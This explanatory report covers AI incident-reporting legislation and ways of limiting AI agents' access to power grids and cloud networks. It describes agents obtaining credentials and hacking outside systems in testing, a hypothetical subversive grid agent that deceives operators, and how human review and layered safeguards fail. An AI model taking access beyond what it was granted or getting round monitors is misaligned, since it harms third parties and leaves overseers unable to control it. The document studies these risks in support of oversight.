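At the end of November, the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wanted to pass it before this Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, a sponsor will have to reintroduce it. Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce a kill switch bill in the Senate in September, but *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators did not expect the AI bills before them to move.

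### The SAFE AI Act draft and its rivals

The SAFE AI Act, backed by House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, was still a discussion draft on 4 December. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally, including research models like the one in July. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would bear directly on Hugging Face's losses.

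The draft would let the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, require companies to maintain set levels of human oversight and limit how fast capabilities grow. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organizations to do the testing, and neither would override stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing new obligations on incident reporting and other subjects.

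### Where to set the threshold

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the state laws require a developer to know too much before it reports anything. Someone has to investigate an agent's behaviour to decide whether it counts as deception and shows increased risk, but a report is supposed to prompt that investigation. They would base the duty to report on how much the government could learn from an event, so it would also cover unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in hacking or biology, and security failures. Developers would have to report loss of control even if nobody was hurt.

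Later disclosures strengthen their case. KQED observed in July that Google and other developers could have had similar incidents without disclosing them. Google has since revealed that Gemini hacked three companies during testing in May, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. If the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold, many of these incidents probably did too, and governments had to wait for the companies to disclose them.

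The original FRONTIER Act proposed a lower threshold. Three of its four triggers required no harm: unauthorized access to weights, deception of the developer, and loss of control. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post by a non-lawyer on the forum LessWrong, the loss-of-control trigger covers any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. Trahan has since outlined a revised version but had not released its text by the end of November, so the triggers may change.

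The practical objection to a low reporting threshold is that an agency could receive more reports than it can handle. The Institute for Law & AI cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour. If a low threshold produced 30,000 reports a year and an official needed two hours to read and follow up each one, the work would take 60,000 hours, or about 33 full-time staff. A company with $500 million in revenue could afford to write a paragraph about each incident, but an agency could easily miss an important report. Arnold and Llerena would accept a broad reporting duty only where the reports are brief, and would require more demanding disclosures only for narrower categories of incident. They also want agencies to have the power to stop requiring reports on kinds of incident that have become well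 understood.

The effect on testing is harder to deal with, because a duty to report every finding would penalize the developers that look hardest for deception and so find more of it. Some developers might respond by running gentler tests or writing less down. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a minimum standard of risk assessment, so that nobody can avoid reporting by not looking, and letting companies submit anonymized and combined results at regular intervals. For an urgent event, a company could send a brief notice first and a full account once it has dealt with the problem.

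Exempting all structured testing from reporting protects candour, but it excludes the most informative events so far, because the July breach and the incidents at Google and Anthropic all began in tests. A narrower exemption could cover what an agent does inside the test environment and end when the agent reaches an outside system. Developers could then test for deception as aggressively as they liked without reporting each result, but would have to report an agent that attacked someone else's servers.

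OpenAI now wants a stronger law in California, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that the law was still strong but the work was not done. In September, Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois called the intrusion a "warning shot" and asked leading AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). A pact could cover events below the legal threshold without new legislation, but it would depend on companies being willing to report on themselves.

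## Giving AI agents access to power grids and other infrastructure

Reporting laws apply only after something has gone wrong. The company that runs a power grid makes an earlier decision when it chooses what an AI agent can see and do there. The argument for keeping that access narrow has four steps:

1. An AI system's access bounds the harm it can do directly. An agent that cannot operate a switch cannot cause a blackout by operating one.
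2. Subversion takes away people's chance to intervene before harm occurs.
3. Failures in infrastructure spread quickly and are hard to undo.
4. Once a company depends on a system, switching it off is costly, so people hesitate to do it.

If all four steps hold, a rate of misbehaviour that is tolerable in an agent that writes sales reports would be unacceptable in one that runs a power grid. The argument does not require a precise estimate of that rate, which laboratory tests cannot provide. But every step has exceptions, and these exceptions affect which limits are worth having.

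### Context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research base their practical advice on the first step. Researchers have not agreed on which capabilities would let an AI system escape human control, or how strong they would have to be. Apollo therefore concentrates on three things outside the model that people can change now.

An AI system's deployment context is what people use it for and the environment it runs in. Apollo calls a context high-stakes if a malfunction would have severe effects, and if complexity or lack of time would help the malfunction cause further failures. An AI system that transcribes an army's old documents and one that helps select targets run in the same environment, but only the second is in a high-stakes context. Apollo's examples of high-stakes contexts come from critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. It would rule out a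 few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

An affordance is a resource or opportunity in the environment that an AI system can use to affect the world, such as an internet connection or a link to a switch. Permissions determine what an agent may do with its affordances. For example, an agent might have a connection to a social media site and permission to read posts but not to publish them.

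A permission is a rule that other software has to enforce, so a flaw in that software can make the rule worthless. If an agent has no link to a switch, it has to find or create one before it can operate the switch. Removing an affordance, such as this link, is therefore the stronger measure where the agent can do its job without it.

Stix and colleagues demonstrate the method on a hypothetical email assistant. Its designers propose to give it internet access and let it delete messages. It doesn't need internet access, because the user can supply any missing information. It doesn't need to delete messages either, because archiving them clears the inbox just as well and can be undone. The researchers then restrict its remaining permissions. The assistant can see when the user is busy but not why, can attach files from only one folder, and needs the user's approval to send anything. The researchers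 recommend repeating this review at set intervals and whenever the risk changes, for example when a more capable model replaces the old one.

### A grid agent with three levels of access

Suppose a regional electricity company wants an agent to help its control room manage the switches that connect and disconnect power lines. The company could give the agent one of three levels of access.

| Access | The agent's job | Harm a subversive agent could do |
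|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read sensor data and write reports | Leave a fault out of a report, or disclose sensitive data |
| Advisory | Recommend switching that an operator then carries out | Recommend harmful switching and give a plausible reason |
| Command | Operate the switches itself | Cut off customers or overload equipment |

A read-only agent cannot move a switch, but it can still contribute to an accident. If operators have stopped checking the sensors because the agent's reports are usually good, a report that omits an overheating transformer could be as damaging as a bad command. The word "directly" in the first step therefore matters, because restricting access limits only what the agent does itself, and its influence over people depends on how much they rely on it.

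When an AI agent has only advisory access, the safeguard is the operator's judgement. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO, describes a hypothetical case in which this safeguard fails. An attacker tampers with a source that a grid company's AI assistant relies on, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. The operator, short of time and tired of alarms, may accept the recommendation because it appears to follow procedure. A misaligned agent could make the same recommendation without an outside attacker.

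Command access adds speed. Suppose that the agent issues two commands a second and that ten minutes pass before anyone looks:

unreviewed commands = commands per minute × minutes before anyone looks = 120 × 10 = 1,200

If the company limits the agent to five commands a minute, the number falls to 50. If an operator has to approve each command in advance, no command goes unreviewed, however long the operator takes.

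These figures don't measure how much harm each command does. A single command that disconnects the main line into a city could do more harm than the other 1,199 combined, so a company also needs to limit which switches the agent can operate and how many customers it can affect at once. A rate limit is most useful against an agent that keeps repeating a small mistake.

The weakness of prior approval is that an operator can't properly check commands as fast as the agent can issue them. At two commands a second, the operator would have half a second for each one. If a proper check takes two minutes, the agent works 240 times more slowly than it would alone. The company would then be tempted to let operators approve commands in batches without reading them. A workable compromise is to require approval only for commands that could affect many customers or take equipment near its limits, provided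 that something other than the agent decides which commands those are.

### Operation faster than human response

The agent in this example concealed nothing, but it issued 1,200 commands before anyone checked. The second step of the argument is therefore too narrow, because people can lose the chance to intervene through speed alone. Subversion would make the delay longer. If the agent also reported that everything was normal and nobody checked for an hour, it could issue 7,200 commands.

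Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long studied accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied three of their methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company. One method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, describes a system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. Analysts take each command and ask how it could lead to a hazard. For an operator's command to stop the grid agent, there are four possibilities:

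- The operator never gives the command, perhaps because no alarm reached the control room.
- The operator gives it when stopping is itself dangerous, such as halfway through restoring power to a hospital.
- The operator gives it too late.
- The operator lifts it too soon, before anyone has found the fault.

Carlucci and colleagues highlight the third possibility, in which a company stops an agent only after it has produced something harmful. Staff may see the danger but have to follow a slow procedure before they can act, or the warning may sit in a queue. When the public documents the researchers used give a figure for the delay between an agent's interaction and human review, it is about 30 minutes. In that time the grid agent could issue 3,600 commands, or 150 under the rate limit. Such a delay would be far too long for a live grid, though it may be acceptable for code that has not yet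 gone into use.

Another method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, is used to find ways that ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident. The most important finding is that safeguards can weaken together. Staff add exceptions to permissions, drop monitoring rules that never seem to catch anything, and review more work in the same number of hours. Each change is reasonable, but they all reduce safety and result from the same pressures.

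For example, suppose that a company has three independent safeguards and that each misses 10 per cent of dangerous commands. All three miss the same command one time in a thousand:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If each safeguard's miss rate triples from 10 to 30 per cent, the chance that all three fail rises 27-fold, from 1 in 1,000 to 27 in 1,000.

A new model can suddenly create a similar gap because the company adjusted its monitors to the previous model. Reviewers may also read an agent's explanation before its work and then check only whether the two match. Even careful reviewers can make this mistake, so giving them more time would not be enough to prevent it.

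Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, and they present these hazards as candidates for companies to check against their own systems. Their analysis of gradual weakening also assumes that nobody is deliberately working around the safeguards. A subversive agent would do exactly that, so the risk would probably be greater than their analysis suggests.

The second step of the argument is also too strong, because an agent can subvert only the oversight it can reach. A separate meter that the agent cannot alter would still show that a line had lost power, and a technician could still disconnect the agent by hand.

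### How failures spread

Electricity grids illustrate the third step well because lines share their load. Suppose three lines supply a town, and each carries 80 megawatts but can carry up to 100. If one is disconnected, the other two have to carry 120 megawatts each. This overloads them, so protective equipment disconnects them too, and the town loses all its power. Grid companies normally keep enough spare capacity to survive the loss of one line, but an agent that makes the same mistake on several lines can use up that margin.

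In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) warn that a mistake in a decentralized power grid run by AI could cause a widespread blackout. They describe a hypothetical smart grid in which AI agents that trade electricity make prices unstable by copying one another. Limiting each agent's permissions would do little to prevent this instability, because it comes from many permitted trades.

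Stix and colleagues estimated the cost of a scenario in which between 5 and 15 per cent of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union goes unmet for three months. Their estimate of about $2.26 trillion puts the scenario in the middle of their three degrees of severity. By the same method, a one-day shortage would cost about $25 billion.

All of these scenarios are constructed, so they show how a failure could spread but not how often it would. Even within the same company, some failures are harder to undo than others. Operators may be able to reconnect an undamaged line in minutes, but replacing a destroyed transformer takes much longer, and a billing error can wait until morning. The third step therefore applies to particular functions, and "infrastructure" is too broad a category for deciding how much access an agent should have.

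### The cost of switching an agent off

In the fourth step, a company comes to depend on an agent that has worked well for years. A control room that once needed 12 operators might now run with four. If the agent begins to behave oddly during a storm and the supervisor switches it off, four people have to do the work of 12, which they may not have practised for years. Keeping the agent running could be the safer choice that night, even though the off switch works.

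Such dependence on an agent would be a passive loss of control, as with the hospital that could no longer order its own medicines. It would also make subversion more dangerous, because people would have a reason to accept the agent's reassurances.

A company can avoid much of this dependence by keeping the conventional automation that the agent replaced, rehearsing manual operation, and employing enough people to do it. These precautions use up part of the savings that justified using the agent, so a company that counts the full savings from reducing its staff has probably not budgeted for switching the agent off.

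### AI companies' own computing infrastructure

Apollo counts AI research and development among its high-stakes environments, partly because AI systems that speed up AI research could make capabilities grow very quickly. AI companies also give their agents unusually broad access. Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control in this setting as the point at which people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or halt AI's changes to code, infrastructure or testing in time to prevent serious harm.

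Grid operators can keep the software that monitors an AI agent separate from the equipment the agent controls. This separation is harder for an AI company, where the agent may be working on the monitoring software itself. The public documents describe coding agents that can read the code of their own safeguards and are technically able to try to change it.

Harm can build up slowly when an agent writes code and tests, the company adds them to its shared codebase, and the agent later uses that codebase as a guide to good work. If the agent has a consistent bias, the tests that should reveal it may come to have the same bias. This can happen without any single change being alarming enough for a reviewer to reject.

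Carlucci and colleagues also found that the companies' documents mention a power to pause or restrict a model but do not say who holds it. The documents do say that an executive-level safety team can allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete. The companies may have decided internally who can pause or restrict a model. If they have not, an agent could keep running while staff work out who can stop it.

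Ordinary infrastructure depends on cloud computing, because hospitals, banks and other businesses run on the same data centres. One wrongly configured network device can cause a regional outage that affects millions of people, according to *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work at Microsoft, where they built access controls for agents that help run a cloud network.

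### Eight months of access controls at Microsoft

The Microsoft system governed more than 20 agents across hundreds of data centres for eight months. Each request from an agent had to pass five checks:

1. whether the agent and the person it was acting for belonged to an approved group
2. whether the agent could use that tool
3. whether it could perform that operation with the tool
4. whether the details were acceptable, such as which environment the operation would affect
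5. whether the circumstances allowed it, for example only during an active incident and on no more than ten devices.

An agent could never do more than the person who had delegated the task, and its own limits usually allowed it much less. It could read information about network devices through an intermediary, but could not change the devices or connect to them directly. When an agent judged a change necessary, it passed the job to a "playbook", a fixed sequence of steps that people had written, reviewed and tested. The riskiest changes needed approval from several people, and agents could not start the approval process.

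Malik and colleagues report no unauthorized changes in the eight months. The system detected 47 attempts to gain higher privileges and blocked them all, and it wrongly refused only 0.3 per cent of legitimate operations. They also found that agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope, which they attribute to agents hallucinating abilities. An agent can therefore try to exceed its limits without intending to subvert them, and the same controls are useful whether or not it intends to.

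The result is encouraging but limited. The people who built the system also evaluated it, in ordinary use and without a comparison group, and they could count only the attempts they detected. All 47 of those attempts failed, but even if they were independent, the true success rate could be as high as 6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

The agents also had no permission to change core systems or devices, so the deployment did not test command access. The deployment is better evidence for an option between advisory and command access, in which an agent chooses from a list of tested procedures. For example, an electricity company could write 20 safe switching sequences and let its agent request any of them. The agent could still choose the wrong sequence or request one at the wrong time, but it could not create its own.

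Malik and colleagues acknowledge that their controls do not fully cover agents that pass work to one another. If one agent misreads a fault and a second acts on its conclusion, both may stay within their own permissions and still produce a combined result that nobody would have approved.

### What operators use and what governments advise

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published joint advice on using AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its Australian counterpart led the work. The advice, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, lists established and potential uses of AI at each level of an industrial site.

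| Level | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|
| Sensors and other field devices | Supplying data to train predictive models |
| Local controllers | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| Supervision of one process | Early warnings of equipment faults |
| Supervision of a whole site | Predicting maintenance needs and making recommendations to operators |
| Business networks | AI agents and large language models that improve workflows and analyse exported data |

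Most AI near physical equipment is predictive software that does one narrow job, while language models and agents are typically used on the business side. The listed examples don't show how many companies use each one. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents as "increasingly proposed" for power systems and other critical fields, which is a weaker claim than saying that agents already run them.

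The separation may not last, because equipment makers have begun to build AI into their products. CISA cites models that predict changes in a grid's frequency, and notes that some devices with built-in AI need an internet connection to work. Replacing an old device could therefore give an electricity company both an AI system and a new route into its network. CISA advises companies to ask suppliers what AI a product contains, whether it can work without constant internet access, and how to turn the AI off.

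CISA's advice on access is close to Apollo's:

- Companies should almost certainly not let large language models make safety decisions.
- They should limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved.
- They should send data out to the AI system, so that it has no permanent connection into the control network.
- They should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails.
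- They should log the AI's actions under an identity of its own, so that investigators can tell them apart from those of people and other machines.

CISA also warns that an AI system in direct control can make a problem worse before operators know about it, the hazard in the example of 1,200 commands. To keep staff from losing their skills, CISA recommends training them to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

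The advice is voluntary, and CISA notes that existing technical standards for AI mostly concern office computing. Its table of risks covers outside manipulation, declining accuracy, invented information and overreliance, but not deception of operators by the AI itself. Many of the measures would still work against a deceptive system, because even a deceptive agent cannot send commands to a control network it isn't connected to. Asking the AI to explain its decisions is less reliable, since a deceptive agent could give a false explanation.

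### Protective equipment and air gaps

A faulty or hostile program can do less damage to a power grid than its permissions suggest, because grids have other safeguards. Protective relays disconnect a line when the current is too high, without waiting for a command from a control room or an AI agent. Some companies also use air gaps, meaning they keep control systems physically unconnected to outside networks.

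This is a good objection to scenarios in which an agent destroys a grid just by sending bad commands. It is weaker against blackout scenarios, because relays protect equipment and may cut off customers to do it. In the example of the three lines, the relays worked correctly and the town still lost power. Relays also help only if the agent cannot change their settings, so a company should keep those settings out of the agent's reach.

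An air gap is effective while it exists, but a company that wants an outside agent to operate its switches has to open a connection through it. The company could instead run the model on a computer inside the isolated network, which would keep outsiders away from the agent but leave the agent connected to the switches. A link that carries data only outwards preserves most of the protection and is enough for read-only and advisory agents.

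### The benefits of access

Refusing access also has drawbacks. CISA illustrates the possible benefits of AI with a fictional company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, reduce downtime by 25 per cent and cut maintenance costs by 15 per cent. On a real grid, fewer failures would mean fewer people without heating or medical equipment, so a ban on all AI could do more harm than it prevented.

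But the fictional company could reach those targets with read-only access, because the AI only has to study sensor readings and maintenance records. The case for command access should therefore rest on what it adds. It might restore power faster after a storm, when operators have hundreds of switches to consider. Malik and colleagues also point out that agents with read-only access are of limited use in running a network, which is why they added the playbooks. The company should compare each extra permission with the next safest way of getting the same benefit.

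### Limiting AI systems' power without solving alignment

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and reject treating it as a separate species. They argue that people can and should stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, according to a reading group's summary, Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

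Their argument depends on distinguishing intelligence from power. An AI system may reason very well but can do little harm if people limit what it can affect. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence* summarizes their view that existing safeguards, including audits, circuit breakers and failsafes, can keep AI governable without breakthroughs in alignment. They expect more human work to consist of specifying tasks for AI, monitoring it and intervening when necessary.

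Narayanan and Kapoor thus agree with much of the argument for limiting access. If limiting an agent's access limits the harm it can do, a company can make a grid agent safer without knowing what the agent is pursuing. Stix and colleagues at Apollo also argue that an AI system could cause a disaster through a simple malfunction, so people would need to limit its access even if researchers solved alignment completely.

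The main disagreement is about whether such limits will last. Stix and colleagues predict that society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough access and ability to cause a serious loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. They say this could happen if the system obtains access that nobody meant it to have, or if people grant it too much.

The intrusion into Hugging Face supports the first possibility, because OpenAI's agents obtained credentials that nobody had given them and used these on another company's servers. An agent can therefore have more access than it was officially given. Microsoft's experience is evidence against it, since its controls stopped every attempt they detected. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite those controls as an example of well-designed limits. Together, the cases suggest that limiting access is feasible but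 that even a capable company can fail to do it. An electricity company with a small security team may find it harder.

The second possibility depends on competition. If one company cuts costs by letting its agent operate switches, its rivals come under pressure to do the same. Stix and colleagues expect such economic and strategic pressure to widen agents' permissions even where people are careful at first. This is a forecast, but there is already some evidence of the pressure. Thapa and colleagues report that infrastructure organizations are adopting generative AI and agents faster than their methods for checking them are maturing. Microsoft is a partial counterexample, because it competes intensely in AI and still denied its agents the power to change network devices.

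Slow adoption would also help if grid companies used the extra time to build safeguards. Narayanan's slides on the essay *AI as Normal Technology* separate the invention of a technology from its spread and stress the gap between AI models and useful products. Grid companies have particular reasons to move slowly, including old equipment and strict safety certification.

Stix and colleagues go further and conclude that a society in a state of vulnerability would very probably face a serious loss of control eventually, because it could never rule out every malfunction. That conclusion needs an assumption about how the risk changes over time. If the chance of a disaster stays at 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is about 39 per cent. If safeguards improve fast enough to halve that yearly risk every year, the total chance never rises above about 2 per cent. The outcome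 depends on whether safeguards improve faster than access and capabilities grow, and neither side has evidence that settles this.

A company can at least make it harder for an agent's permissions to widen unnoticed by making them expire. In Microsoft's system, the elevated access needed for configuration changes lasts no more than eight hours, and agents can use it only through a playbook. An electricity company could apply the same time limit to its grid agent. Someone would then have to decide before each shift whether the agent still needed to operate the switches.
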